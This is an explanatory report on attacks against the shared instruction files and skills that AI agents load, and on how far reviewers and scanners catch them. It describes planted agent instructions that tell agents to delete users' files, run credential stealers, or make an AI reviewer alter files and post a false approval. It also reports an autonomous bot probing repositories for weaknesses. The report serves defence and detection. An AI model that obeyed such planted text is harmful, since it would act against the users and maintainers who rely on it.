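# Detecting malicious contributions to the shared instruction files that AI agents read

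## What agents read, who may change it, and where it is checked

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as opening files, running commands, or calling web services, and reads the results before its next step. People steer agents mostly with text. Users type some of this text for a particular task, but much of it now sits in shared collections, here called instruction corpora, that many agents load and many people can edit. A stranger who gets one harmful line into a corpus can steer every agent that loads it. Whoever runs a corpus therefore needs to know how often a reviewer or a scanner would notice that line, and which contribution rules would still work against a patient attacker, who contributes honestly for months or years before doing any harm.

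### Skills, prompt libraries and instruction files

The largest corpora consist of skills. According to the official site of the Agent Skills standard, a skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, which has a name, a description, and then prose instructions for a particular task. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen agent products have since adopted it. A skill hub is a public site where anyone can publish, find and install skills.

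An agent instruction file belongs to one project. The two common names are AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which is the name used by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The AGENTS.md project calls its format a README for agents, a place for build steps, test commands and conventions. The format has no required fields. If the file lists test commands, the agent will try to run them. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md at the start of every session. Anthropic stresses that the model treats the contents as context, not as enforced configuration, so the file can influence what the model does but can't block any action.

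Prompt libraries, collections of saved prompts that a user calls up by name, are the loosest of these forms and now differ little from skills. In Claude Code, a saved prompt for deploying a program creates the same command as a skill for deploying it, and Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* describes saved prompts as merged into skills.

In the common set-up, an agent acts on a stranger's text with its user's permissions because it has no others. It runs on the user's computer with the user's access to files and accounts, and the text of a skill enters the same context as the user's own request, with nothing to mark it as untrusted. If the text contains an instruction to read a file or run a script, the agent follows it using that access. The model receives only the output of a bundled script, never its source code, as Li and colleagues point out, so it cannot tell what else the script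 did.

A skill's author can list the tools it uses, but the standard doesn't require agent products to restrict the skill to those tools. Claude Code runs the listed tools without prompting the user and keeps all other tools available. Anthropic advises people to review this list in a repository's skills before running Claude Code there. The damage a malicious skill can do depends on where it runs. The same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox when a developer uses it through Anthropic's API, but with full local privileges in Claude Code unless the user turns on its isolation modes.

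### One harmless skill, from author to agent

A good example is summarize-changes, a skill in Anthropic's documentation. It instructs the agent to summarise the user's uncommitted code changes in two or three bullet points and then list any risks, such as missing error handling. Suppose its author wants to share it.

One way a skill reaches users is through a project's repository. The author opens a pull request, which is a proposed change hosted on a site such as GitHub. Other people can comment on it, and so can AI reviewers, which are language-model tools that read and comment on changes. A maintainer, someone with the right to accept changes into the project, then merges or rejects it. Merging both publishes and installs the skill, because Claude Code loads a repository's skills for anyone who starts a session there.

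Contributors upload directly to a hub, without anyone merging their changes. ClawHub is the public registry for OpenClaw, an agent that went viral in the first half of 2026. Anyone with an old enough GitHub account can upload to it, according to OpenClaw's *ClawHub* overview. Each upload creates an "immutable" version record (OpenClaw, *How ClawHub Works*), and scanners then check the release. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists four components: SkillSpector from the chipmaker NVIDIA, A.I.G from Tencent, the malware service VirusTotal, and the hub's own risk analysis, which mainly checks whether the name, summary, requested access and actual content fit together. Other hubs do less. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tabulated the scanners on five hubs and found none on two of them, SkillsMP and skills.rest.

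Users can do their own check at installation. The listing page shows the audit result, owner, version and download count, and OpenClaw advises users to install only what they understand and trust. In a company, an administrator may do this review for everyone, and Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* includes a checklist for it.

An agent loads skills in stages. At startup it reads only the name and description of each installed skill. When a request seems to match a description, it reads the whole SKILL.md and then follows the instructions, opening other files or running scripts as needed. Because the skill's author writes the description, the author has a good deal of influence over when the skill is used. With summarize-changes, Claude Code also runs a command that lists the user's edits, and it pastes the output into the skill's text before the model sees any of that text. The remaining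 checks belong to the agent product and its user: permission prompts, a sandbox if there is one, and in Claude Code a dialog that asks for approval when a project's CLAUDE.md imports files from outside the working directory.

When the author publishes version 1.1, a project that uses the file needs another pull request and another decision by a maintainer. On ClawHub, the scanners check the new release, but one command updates every installed skill, and the user may never read the new text. Li and colleagues consider this one of the format's structural faults, because users approve a skill by its identity and not by the version of its content, so their approval carries over to later edits. Users can report a skill, and moderators can hide its listing or ban the account, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*. These actions don't remove copies on users' machines or in other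 repositories.

### How much of this text there is

The best count of instruction files comes from *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026). It covers the 22,854 public repositories that GitHub's search returned on 16 October 2026 for thirteen programming languages, limited to those with recent activity and at least 1,000 stars (user bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). Of these, 6,006 (26.3%) had an AGENTS.md or a CLAUDE.md in their top folder. Among the 89 most-starred, the share was 59.6%. Among projects with these files, the median length of the instructions was 818 words, a tenth had more than 3,010 words, and 81.8% had edited their instructions since creating them.

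Instruction files are more common in repositories where agents already work. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,000 repositories that had received pull requests from coding agents and looked for four file formats, including those of GitHub Copilot and Cursor. It found at least one in 66.2% of the more popular half of the repositories and 50.2% of the less popular half.

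Hubs are orders of magnitude larger. SkillsMP indexes over four million skill files, some of which may be duplicates, and Yang and colleagues crawled 85,130 skills on ClawHub. *After the Party* (2026), a study of ClawHub's growth, found that the number of visible skills there nearly doubled in 91 days during the first half of 2026, and that the top 10% of skills received 46.93% of all downloads. Human reviewers could therefore cover nearly half of what users download by carefully reading the top tenth. That would still mean reading thousands of skills, and an attacker can inflate download counts.

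### Why prose is harder to check than code

Compilers, type checkers and test suites often catch broken changes to code, because each encodes some definition of "correct" and rejects what fails it. A rule in prose has no equivalent. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, observe that no automatic check can establish whether such a rule is true, necessary, current or safe. They give the example of an AGENTS.md that directed agents to build with a release of the Go language that didn't exist when the rule was written. Running an agent on a set of test tasks with the new rule in place measures what the instructions cause on those tasks, but it doesn't establish whether the edit should be there. Review by a reader is therefore the only check, and over 70% of the changes in the paper's census got no substantive review, meaning review that raises at least one real point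 about the content.

Malicious changes can pass code checks too, because compilers accept malicious code that is well written and tests are rarely designed to detect sabotage. Still, code has a fixed meaning that a patient reader can in principle work out line by line. The effect of a sentence in a SKILL.md depends on which model reads it and what the user asked for, and inspecting the text cannot cover every combination.

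The standard defence against hostile text doesn't work for skills either. Prompt injection usually means instructions that an attacker has hidden in something the model should treat as data, such as a web page or an email, so a defender can look for commands where there should be none. In a skill, every line is an instruction, so this search would flag the whole file. Li and colleagues compare this with databases, where a well-built query sends the command and the user's values through separate channels so that a value can never become a command, whereas a SKILL.md has only one channel. Scanners that search for suspicious commands anyway will flag innocent ones. In the detector study by Yang and colleagues, one flagged line was just an instruction to continue to the third phase of a pipeline without asking the user first.

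An unexplained rule, or one that conflicts with the file next to it, is very weak evidence of an attack, because legitimate files contain many of both. Zarzycki estimates that 74.0% of directives come with no reason, based on a language model's labelling of individual statements. Dawarich, a popular location-history application, has an AGENTS.md that specifies one tool for checking JavaScript formatting and a CLAUDE.md that requires another. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of corresponding sections by hand and found divergent guidance in 16.1%.

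### Malicious, suspicious, risky, benign

Counting what a check misses requires a definition of "malicious". For their study of detectors, Yang and colleagues classified skills by intent, meaning whether the skill is designed to compromise its user, and by harm, meaning whether its behaviour can cause damage, whatever the author intended. A skill with malicious intent is *malicious* even if it would do no damage. If the intent can't be determined, the skill is *suspicious*. A skill with legitimate intent is *risky* if its behaviour could do harm and *benign* if there is no sign that it could.

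Summarize-changes, as Anthropic wrote it, is benign. Imagine that an author adds a last step which saves each set of edits to a folder the whole company can open, because colleagues like to follow along. Sooner or later those edits will include a password that somebody forgot to take out. The author has been careless, and the skill is risky. Now imagine that the author adds the same step in order to collect the passwords. The skill is malicious, and its text may be identical to the careless version, word for word. (Had the author added an encoded passage that no reviewer could account for, it would be suspicious.)

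So a reviewer has to judge intent partly from the instruction's context: where the data goes, whether the description discloses this, and who benefits. ClawHub's audit makes a related distinction between risk level, which measures how much power a release has, and audit status, which is advice on how to react. For example, a skill that publishes posts to a user's account can carry medium risk even when nothing is wrong with it.

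Even specialists disagree about whether particular skills are malicious. Yang and colleagues re-examined 157 skills from public registries that earlier researchers had labelled malicious. They confirmed 95 and reclassified 34 as benign, which leaves 28 as risky or suspicious. They excluded risky and suspicious skills from their tests because the detectors don't explicitly distinguish those categories. A detector's published score therefore depends on which skills the dataset's builders counted as malicious.

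### Recall, false positives, precision and F1

A detector, or scanner, is a program that labels a skill or a change as malicious or safe. Recall is the share of malicious items that it catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are malicious. F1 folds precision and recall into one number,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

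which comes out low whenever either of them is low. With invented counts, here is one detector at work on two collections of 1,000 skills:

| | Test set | Hub |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 500 | 20 |
| Malicious skills caught | 450 | 18 |
| Harmless skills | 500 | 980 |
| Harmless skills flagged | 25 | 49 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 95% | 27% |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.41 |

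The detector has the same recall (90%) and false-positive rate (5%) in both columns. Its precision and F1 are much lower on the hub because malicious skills are rare there, so the harmless skills it flags by mistake outnumber the malicious ones it catches. On the invented hub, a moderator would read 67 flagged skills to find 18 malicious ones, and two more would be among the 933 that passed. Real test sets resemble the first column. Yang and colleagues, for example, used 886 malicious skills and 591 benign ones. Real hubs have a share of malicious skills like that in the second column or an even smaller one, since the 157 skills that Yang and colleagues re-examined came from a search through 98,380. Recall and the false-positive rate can carry over from a benchmark to a hub if the skills in the two are similar, but precision and F1 also require the same proportion of malicious skills.

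## Slow attacks on code projects and what contributor records showed

Recall and precision apply to checks that read the content of a change. Maintainers also consider who sent it, including how long that person has been active, what they have contributed before, and whether anyone vouches for them. A patient attacker builds up a good record before sending a malicious change. The most detailed public accounts of this come from attacks on ordinary code, and researchers have since examined old contribution data to see whether it could have exposed the attacker.

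### XZ Utils, October 2021 to March 2024

XZ Utils is a free compression library, with accompanying tools, that most Linux systems include. Lasse Collin had maintained it since 2009, unpaid and more or less alone. On 29 October 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan sent a first patch to the project's mailing list, a file of settings for text editors. More small patches followed. Cox (2024), in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, assembled the dated record of the affair and thinks these early patches fine even in retrospect. Every one of them had to go through Collin, so there was a check at this stage, but it had nothing to find. (The one oddity from 2021 is in another project, libarchive, where Jia Tan replaced a function with a less safe variant and the maintainers merged the change. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, could not establish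 whether it had anything to do with XZ.)

In April 2022 an account named Jigar Kumar complained on the mailing list that Jia Tan's patches were making no progress, although Collin had merged four of them by then. A second account, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin answered on 8 June that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that XZ was an unpaid hobby project. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over one of the two versions. By 29 June Collin was describing Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

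Cox thinks the complaining accounts were fake, because many of their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, not even in data breaches. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) counted eight new users on the mailing list during 2022, in addition to 29 earlier users. Six of the eight were active only that year.

No rule required Collin to verify Jia Tan's identity or get a second opinion before promoting him. Collin was also doing what other developers recommend. Allbery (2024) pointed out in the Debian thread *Validating tarballs against git repositories* that overloaded maintainers are usually advised to add a co-maintainer and not to hold up work because they lack time to vet everything personally.

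By the end of December 2022 Jia Tan was merging changes himself. Collin still read much of what came in, but he reviewed it as he would a colleague's work, for mistakes and style. After the attack he rechecked the commits one by one and posted notes on the website of Tukaani, the project that publishes XZ. He wrote that he had fixed a memory leak in one of Jia Tan's tests, reverted a change after a few days because he disliked it, and spotted a bug that another change had introduced. He notes twice that he eventually gave in to something Jia Tan wanted. He never reviewed the directory that holds the project's GitHub automation.

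Google's OSS-Fuzz, which feeds malformed input to open-source programs in search of crashes, provided a check from outside the project. In March 2023 Jia Tan applied to become the service's contact for XZ, and Collin approved. In July he asked the service to leave one feature out of its tests. A bot labelled the request ready to merge because he was a listed contact with a history of contributions, and the change went through quickly. According to Lins and colleagues, a Google engineer later explained that developers decide which parts of their project the service tests. The service therefore relied on the project's judgement of whom to trust, and the project had already mistakenly trusted Jia Tan.

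Jia Tan next gained control of releases. Linux distributions built XZ from an archive that a maintainer prepared and signed. Cox dates Jia Tan's first release to March 2023, but Collin says that he made that archive himself and that Jia Tan's were 5.2.12 and 5.4.3 to 5.4.6, all of them clean. A signature shows only who made an archive, and Jia Tan was authorized to make them. Comparing the archive with a trusted copy is a better check. Collin did this once, after he noticed wrong file-ownership data in version 5.4.5 and Jia Tan would not admit to what looked like a simple error. He checked the archive against one he had built locally, found nothing else wrong, and let the release go ahead.

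If anyone did the same for version 5.6.0 in February 2024, they raised no alarm. That archive contained a file missing from the public repository, but many legitimate archives also contain such files. Lins and colleagues examined roughly 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on and found that only 10 used an archive generated automatically from the repository.

Jia Tan had made the first preparatory commit in January. He merged the backdoor on 23 February and released version 5.6.0 the next day. The backdoor would have let the holder of a particular key run commands on affected servers without logging in. Debian took the release into its unstable branch two days later. On 4 March, Red Hat's distributions started showing errors in a memory-checking tool because of the backdoor. It was Jia Tan's job to explain them. He published a false fix, then a real one, and released version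 5.6.1.

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor because logins to his Debian test systems were using too much processor time. In his announcement of 29 March, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reports that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He adds that he is not a security researcher. By then the affected versions were in Debian's development branches and test releases of Fedora, but had hardly reached production systems. Even with the malicious code in front of him, Freund had to infer whether Jia Tan was the culprit or someone whose computer had been broken into. He thought a break-in less likely because Jia Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists.

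Przymus and Durieux examined 1,020 commits, 2,944 GitHub events and 307 mailing-list messages, and found malicious code in eight of the commits. Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024) in *xz backdoor*, gives the same number for the commits he would have to drop to remove the malicious files. Nealon (2025), in *Beneath the Mask*, attributes 17.4% of the project's 2,854 commits to Jia Tan's account, or about 500, so fewer than 2 in every 100 of them were harmful. A reviewer who judged Jia Tan on a sample of these commits would almost certainly have formed a good opinion of him, and the work in that sample would have justified it.

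### event-stream, 2018

The event-stream attacker hardly had to wait to get control of the module. In 2018, hundreds of applications were using event-stream, a JavaScript module with about two million downloads a week. Its author, Dominic Tarr, had stopped using it years before. Someone using the account right9ctrl emailed him and offered to take it over. *Popular NPM Package Compromised* (2018) quotes Tarr as saying, "so I gave it to him".

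According to *stamping on eventstream*, the offer came in September 2018. On the 9th of that month, the new maintainer added a dependency, a second package that installs with the first. *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident*, by Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, describes how this package contained code for stealing from certain users of a Bitcoin wallet named Copay. The security team at npm, the registry that distributes such packages, heard about it on 26 November, 78 days after the commit, and removed the harmful versions that day (npm gives its account in *Details about the event-stream incident*).

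The only safeguard at the handover was Tarr's judgement of a stranger's email, and once he had signed over the access rights, the new maintainer needed nobody's approval. Tarr, writing as dominictarr (2018) in *statement on event-stream compromise*, warned users that many other modules they depend on are now a burden to their authors. Collin was in much the same position four years later, but Jia Tan did several months of useful work before Collin promoted him, whereas right9ctrl apparently needed little more than an email to take over from Tarr.

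Neither discovery came from a review. The code in event-stream called an outdated cryptographic function, and somebody noticed.

### Searching the record for an attacker

The idea of checking contributors automatically predates XZ. *Anomalicious* (Gonzalez, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that reads a repository's commit log and GitHub data but doesn't analyse the code. It applies up to seven rules to each commit. Some check whether the commit touches sensitive types of file, such as build settings, whether it is unusually large for the author or project, and whether the author has worked on those files before. Others cover rejected pull requests and the author's general trustworthiness, which the tool works out from factors such as the age of the account and the number of earlier commits. The tool flags any commit that breaks a large enough share of the rules and lists the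 reasons.

The team tested the tool on 15 repositories, each with a known malicious commit, and it found that commit in 8 of them. This is limited evidence about detecting attackers who earn trust, because 13 of the 15 repositories were infected with the same self-spreading malware, Octopus Scanner, which inserts itself into a developer's project files. The people named on those commits were presumably its victims. In the other two, event-stream and minimap, a person with access to the project deliberately added something unwelcome. The tool found the malicious commit in event-stream. In minimap, a text editor add-on, it flagged 72 other commits but missed the one in which an employee of the company Kite had inserted advertising.

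The event-stream result is also weaker than it looks. The paper's abstract reports the detection rate alongside a low alarm rate, under 1% of commits for most repositories, but the two figures come from different thresholds. The alarm rate comes from a run on 100 ordinary JavaScript projects, in which a commit had to break half of the applicable rules to be flagged. For the malicious set, the team lowered the threshold to 33%. The malicious event-stream commit broke 33.33% of the rules, so the tool would have missed it at the higher threshold. At the lower one, the tool flagged 11 of event-stream's 291 commits, only one of which was known to be malicious. The team chose both thresholds by trying several on the same data they reported, and they call the detection results preliminary.

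Anomalicious rated right9ctrl, an attacker from 2018, as trusted. However, the tool measures the age of an account and the time since its first commit as of the day of the analysis, not the day of the commit. The account was years older when it was analyzed than during the attack, so the rating doesn't show whether a trust score would have missed the attacker at the time.

Nealon's study is the most direct test on XZ. It compares XZ with 19 other dependencies of systemd, the component through which the XZ backdoor reached its target. Nealon loaded the projects' GitHub and commit data into a graph database, which stores people, commits and pull requests as linked points. Nealon then wrote two queries based on what commentators had found odd about Jia Tan's account, JiaT75.

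The first query looks for people who merged their own pull requests without review soon after joining. Of the 1,996 people who had opened a pull request, 40 had ever done this. Nealon kept those who did so within 24 months of their first commit (19 people), then removed anyone whose first commit was more than four years old (leaving 7) and anyone whose dates didn't fit a newcomer (leaving 4). The second query looks for people who wrote more than 5% of a project's commits but were present for less than 20% of its history. With the same four-year filter, it also returned 4 people.

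| Account | Months from first commit to first unreviewed self-merge | Unreviewed self-merges | Share of commits | Share of project history | What Nealon learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiaT75 | 10 | 24 | 17.4% | 12.5% | The attacker |
| Contributor A | 2 | 43 | 6.9% | 4.7% | New principal maintainer, who had met the previous one in person |
| Contributor B | 7 | 7 | not flagged | not flagged | Long-standing contributor with an older email address |
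| Contributor C | 20 | 3 | not flagged | not flagged | Address at the same company as the maintainer |
| Contributor D | not flagged | not flagged | 7.2% | 16.7% | Listed maintainer |
| Contributor E | not flagged | not flagged | 18.4% | 18.3% | Listed maintainer and long-term contributor |

Each query has a precision of 1 in 4. JiaT75 and Contributor A are the only people both queries returned, and Contributor A looks more suspicious than JiaT75, the attacker. Contributor A started merging alone after 2 months instead of 10, did so 43 times instead of 24, and wrote more commits relative to time spent in the project. An in-person meeting and a check of an employer's website cleared Contributor A, but the contribution data includes neither.

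Nealon takes the small number of hits as a sign that the method is workable, and for 20 projects it is, since anyone could look into five innocent people in an afternoon. The method scales badly, though. If the 6,006 repositories with instruction files in Zarzycki's count had honest matches at the same rate, there would be about 1,500 people to investigate. (This is only a rough guide, because the 20 projects are mostly old system libraries with few maintainers.)

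The recall of 1 out of 1 is a larger problem, because Nealon designed the queries around JiaT75 and then found JiaT75 with them. The filters also bias the results. JiaT75's first commit dates from January 2022, so the four-year filter has excluded him from the query's results since January 2026. The 24-month limit would likewise exclude anyone who took longer than that to start merging alone, which matters in a report on attackers who wait for years.

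Still, if somebody had been running the first query in December 2022, when JiaT75 first merged his own pull request, the alert would have arrived 14 months before the backdoor. Collin would have learned nothing new from it, since he knew that his new co-maintainer was merging changes without review and had given him the right to do it. Debian or Red Hat might have found the alert more useful, because they had no part in the promotion and could have used it to decide which dependencies to read more closely.

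### Social warning signs

Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains*, collected XZ's commits, GitHub issues and mailing-list messages from 2008 to 2025 and looked for several signs that might change together. Jia Tan altered 132 lines per file on average, against Collin's 47. Jia Tan's influence on the code base, which they calculated from who had worked on which files, peaked around the time of the malicious commits. Some of his commits came at unusual hours. The issues he opened grew more negative in tone, and his writing fell into two clusters of style, which they read as a hint that two people were sharing the account.

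Most of these signs have an innocent explanation that the group didn't test. By Przymus and Durieux's count, most of the lines Jia Tan changed were documentation and translations, which easily produce large edits. According to Collin's notes, odd time stamps can appear because developers sometimes record a commit in another person's name by agreement, or use a command that resets the date. In one of the commits that outsiders had found suspicious for its time zone, Jia Tan was crediting Collin, who had done much of the work. The clustering method behind the finding of two writing styles divides any collection of texts into as many groups as the user asks for. Two groups separated better than larger numbers did, but Welsh and colleagues report no comparison with an honest developer's writing, so nobody knows how often one person's writing produces two clusters.

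Przymus and Durieux present this in a position paper that proposes how to direct closer inspection, and they say that data on attacks are sparse. The paper gives no false-positive rate. Mailing-list pressure looks like their most promising signal, because unknown accounts seldom lobby for an ordinary newcomer's promotion. But those accounts sent few messages, and Przymus and Durieux found no direct link between them and the attacker.

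All of this work rests on a tiny number of known cases. More data on XZ won't help much, because it would still describe only one attacker. If an undetected attacker like Jia Tan is at work in one of the 19 comparison projects, Nealon will have counted them as normal. Przymus and Durieux acknowledge that hindsight could bias their own reading. The signs they list as suspicious in hindsight (skills that improved fast, a great deal of time invested) would also fit many enthusiastic, honest contributors, and maintainers who treat such people as suspects will lose some of them.

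Contributor history also does little to reveal attackers who take over an existing account. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* sorts recent incidents by root cause, and these incidents include a phished maintainer and a worm that spread with stolen credentials. In both cases, the account's good record was genuine. The survey also includes polyfill.io, a case closer to event-stream, in which the attacker bought the project's domain name and GitHub organisation.

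### From code to instruction text

A contributor who gains the maintainers' trust, as Jia Tan did, can edit a project's AGENTS.md as well as its code. A popular skill whose author has lost interest could also be handed to a malicious new owner, as event-stream was, and the people who have installed it may not notice the change.

Contribution records are less useful for this purpose on hubs, at least. Publishers on ClawHub don't need another person's approval, so the equivalent of Nealon's first query would match all of them. The second query would match hardly anyone, because the sole author of a skill has been present for its whole history. There is also no period of earning maintainers' trust to examine, and often no discussion.

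Repositories already contain the data these tools need, but the tools' assumptions about what is dangerous need changing. With its published settings, Anomalicious doesn't count Markdown files, such as SKILL.md, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, as sensitive, and it leaves them out of its ownership rule. All eight malicious commits it caught had broken the sensitive-file rule, so a malicious edit to an instruction file would have one fewer rule violation counted against it. A user can add Markdown to the list of sensitive files, but in a corpus that is mostly Markdown, nearly every commit would then break the rule, and the rule would no longer help tell commits apart.

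Przymus and Durieux note that documentation and translation work built up Jia Tan's credibility at low risk and without close scrutiny. Code reviewers can be somewhat lenient with such work because a bad sentence in a manual doesn't run, but agents act on the prose in their instruction files, so the same leniency is riskier there. Building such a history has also become easier. Jia Tan seems to have used a grammar checker and translation software to find things to fix, and Przymus and Durieux expected language models to reduce the effort further. A long list of wording fixes is therefore weaker evidence of commitment than it was in 2022.

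Cleaning up after an attack would also be harder in an instruction corpus. Collin finished rechecking the commits two months after the discovery. For some bulk edits, such as one that only reordered lines, his notes include a command that anyone can run to confirm that nothing else changed. Such a command can also check a mechanical edit to prose, but not whether a reworded rule changes how an agent behaves. In June 2023 an account named Hans Jansen contributed a code feature that the backdoor later depended on, and Przymus and Durieux could not determine whether it was a genuine improvement. A cleanup of an instruction corpus would probably leave more contributions unresolved.

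Both attacks were discovered by accident, which is the part of these cases least likely to recur with instruction files. Freund noticed slow logins, and in the event-stream case somebody noticed a call to an outdated function. Malicious code runs alongside other software and tends to break something. An added sentence in a SKILL.md doesn't slow down logins or cause memory checker errors. At most, the agent opens a file or contacts a site that the task didn't require, and someone has to be reading its log to notice.

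## Malicious skills and instruction files found in public

Since July 2025, attackers have repeatedly put harmful text where other people's agents would read it. In all but one of the well-documented cases, nobody had to approve the text before agents could load it.

### Amazon Q, July 2025

Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant from Amazon's cloud company, AWS, is available as an extension for the Visual Studio Code editor. On 13 July 2025, according to CyberInsider, an account named lkmanka58 committed a prompt to the extension's public repository that directed the assistant to delete users' files. The commit changed the product's source code rather than a skill or an AGENTS.md, but the harmful part was an instruction for an agent.

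AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains how the malicious change got into the extension. An access token in the build configuration had more permissions than it should have. The attacker used it to commit the change, and the release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0. AWS found the problem while investigating a related security issue. It revoked the token, withdrew the release and published version 1.85.0. AWS published the bulletin ten days after the commit.

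The malicious code in version 1.84.0 never ran, because it contained a syntax error. The error may have been a mistake, or it may have been deliberate, since the attacker told reporters that the aim was to expose "AI security theater".

### ClawHavoc, January and February 2026

Between 27 and 29 January 2026, attackers published 28 malicious skills on ClawHub, and a much larger batch followed from 31 January to 2 February. These dates come from OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026). Most of the skills posed as tools for trading cryptocurrency, summarising YouTube videos or updating software. Their documentation called for an extra program, which stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallet keys.

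At the time, ClawHub let any GitHub account more than a week old publish skills, according to VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*. OpenSourceMalware saw no evidence that ClawHub scanned them, and found its first malicious skill within minutes because many of the harmful commands were in plain text in the opening paragraph of SKILL.md. Nobody had the job of reviewing these files, but a security specialist who opened them would have recognised many as malicious at once. The campaign is therefore poor evidence that malicious instructions are hard to spot.

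The security company Koi (2026) named the campaign. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov and an OpenClaw agent called Alex audited all 2,857 skills then on the hub. They judged 341 malicious and attributed 335 of those to a single campaign. Yomtov validated each finding himself.

OpenSourceMalware contacted the maintainers several times, but most of the skills were still in OpenClaw's public GitHub repository in early February. ClawHub removed one fake command-line tool on 3 February, but Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that a renamed variant stayed up and had nearly 100 installs. By 16 February, Koi had raised its count of malicious skills to 824. Uploading another copy takes an attacker almost no effort. One account, hightower6eu, had published 354 skills, including 28 versions of the same supposed updater.

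OpenClaw then arranged for VirusTotal to scan every skill published on ClawHub, using a language model that reads the whole package. The hub automatically approves skills judged benign, attaches a warning to suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It rescans all active skills daily. In the announcement, OpenClaw called this "not a silver bullet" and acknowledged that a skill which harms its user purely through natural-language instructions won't match any virus signature.

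### An attempt to replace a CLAUDE.md, February 2026

In late February 2026 a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an autonomous security research agent, was probing public repositories for weaknesses in their automation. One of its targets was ambient-code/platform, a project that used Claude Code as an AI reviewer. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, reconstructed what happened from the project's logs. (Sharma's company, StepSecurity, sells protection against attacks of this kind.)

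The bot opened a pull request that replaced 109 lines of the project's CLAUDE.md with instructions for the AI reviewer to alter another file, commit the change and post an approval. A later pull request presented similar instructions as review policy. The project's workflow loaded the contributor's version of CLAUDE.md before the review started, so the reviewer received the attacker's text as the project's rules.

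The reviewer flagged both pull requests as prompt injection anyway, did not follow the instructions, and recommended closing both without merging. The second review took 89 seconds and cost $0.39. Even if the model had followed the instructions, the workflow would have limited the damage because it allowed only a few commands for reading and commenting. The model couldn't have changed any files, though it could apparently have posted the false approval.

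This is the one case in which a check stopped malicious instruction text before it took effect, but two refusals in two attempts are very little data. If the attempts were independent, a reviewer that obeyed such instructions 78% of the time would still refuse both about 5% of the time. The attack was also blatant, since it removed most of the project's documentation and gave orders to the reviewer. A patient attacker would be more likely to add one line that affects agents only after the merge.

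Datadog, a monitoring company, was another target of the same bot. Its engineers Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper report in *When an AI agent came knocking* that their AI reviewer raised an alert 33 seconds after the bot opened a malicious pull request, but the project's automation had run the attacker's command 16 seconds before the alert. That command failed, but a second one 18 minutes later let the bot push a harmless commit to a new branch. Restrictions on the main branch and on the automation's permissions prevented anything worse. These pull requests attacked the automation directly, not through agent instructions. The bot also tried to manipulate an agent that sorts Datadog's incoming issues, but the agent refused twice.

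Hamsen and colleagues still advise treating such an agent as fallible. A bot can easily make 100 prompt injection attempts, and they cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with that many has a 21.7% chance of getting at least one past Claude Opus 4.6. They also give a figure of 40.7% for the older Sonnet 4.5.

### Harmless clones that turned malicious, July 2026

Paperclip is a popular AI tool that comes with a set of skills. On 2 July 2026, an account named karli-paperclip copied Paperclip's entire repository into a look-alike organisation on GitHub. Three days later, the copied skills appeared on skills.sh, a hub run by Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes what happened next.

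The skill files were identical to the originals when the hub first listed them, and one soon showed 2,264 installs. On 6 July the account put malicious code elsewhere in the repository. On 11 July it added harmful installation instructions to the skills themselves. An agent that followed these instructions would run a program that sent passwords and access keys to the attacker. That day the family reached number 8 on the hub's list of trending skills.

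A reviewer who read every line of the skills on 5 July would have found nothing wrong and been right to approve them. The attacker owned the repository, so the later change needed no approval. The Next Web's *Malicious AI 'skills' turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* attributes the trick to patience, but the attacker waited only six days after the first listing, whereas Jia Tan worked on XZ for more than two years.

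Zenity Labs found the skills late on 1 August while running a large batch of skills in a sandbox for a conference talk. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of the report. The harmful instructions had been online for about three weeks, and copies may remain on users' machines and in other repositories.

The same attacker also uploaded two Python packages to PyPI, the main registry for Python code. Defenders caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour, whereas the skills took weeks to catch. Since the same attacker was behind both, the difference probably has more to do with how closely people watch the two sites than with the attacker's ability. The first package, from 13 July, sent stolen data to the same internet address as the skills. Anyone who had searched skills.sh for that address could have found the skills more than two weeks earlier.

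The hub's counters for these skills totaled more than 1.7 million installs. Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people that represents, because the counters don't identify unique users and many of the skills refer to one another.

In a press release on 6 August, Zenity (2026) reported dozens of other malicious skills. One had gone unnoticed for several months, collected over 250,000 installs and entered the top 150 on a major hub. Zenity sells agent security, as The Next Web points out, and it used the same release to launch AI Total, a free service for running skills in a sandbox.

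### The AGENTS.md reports of October 2026

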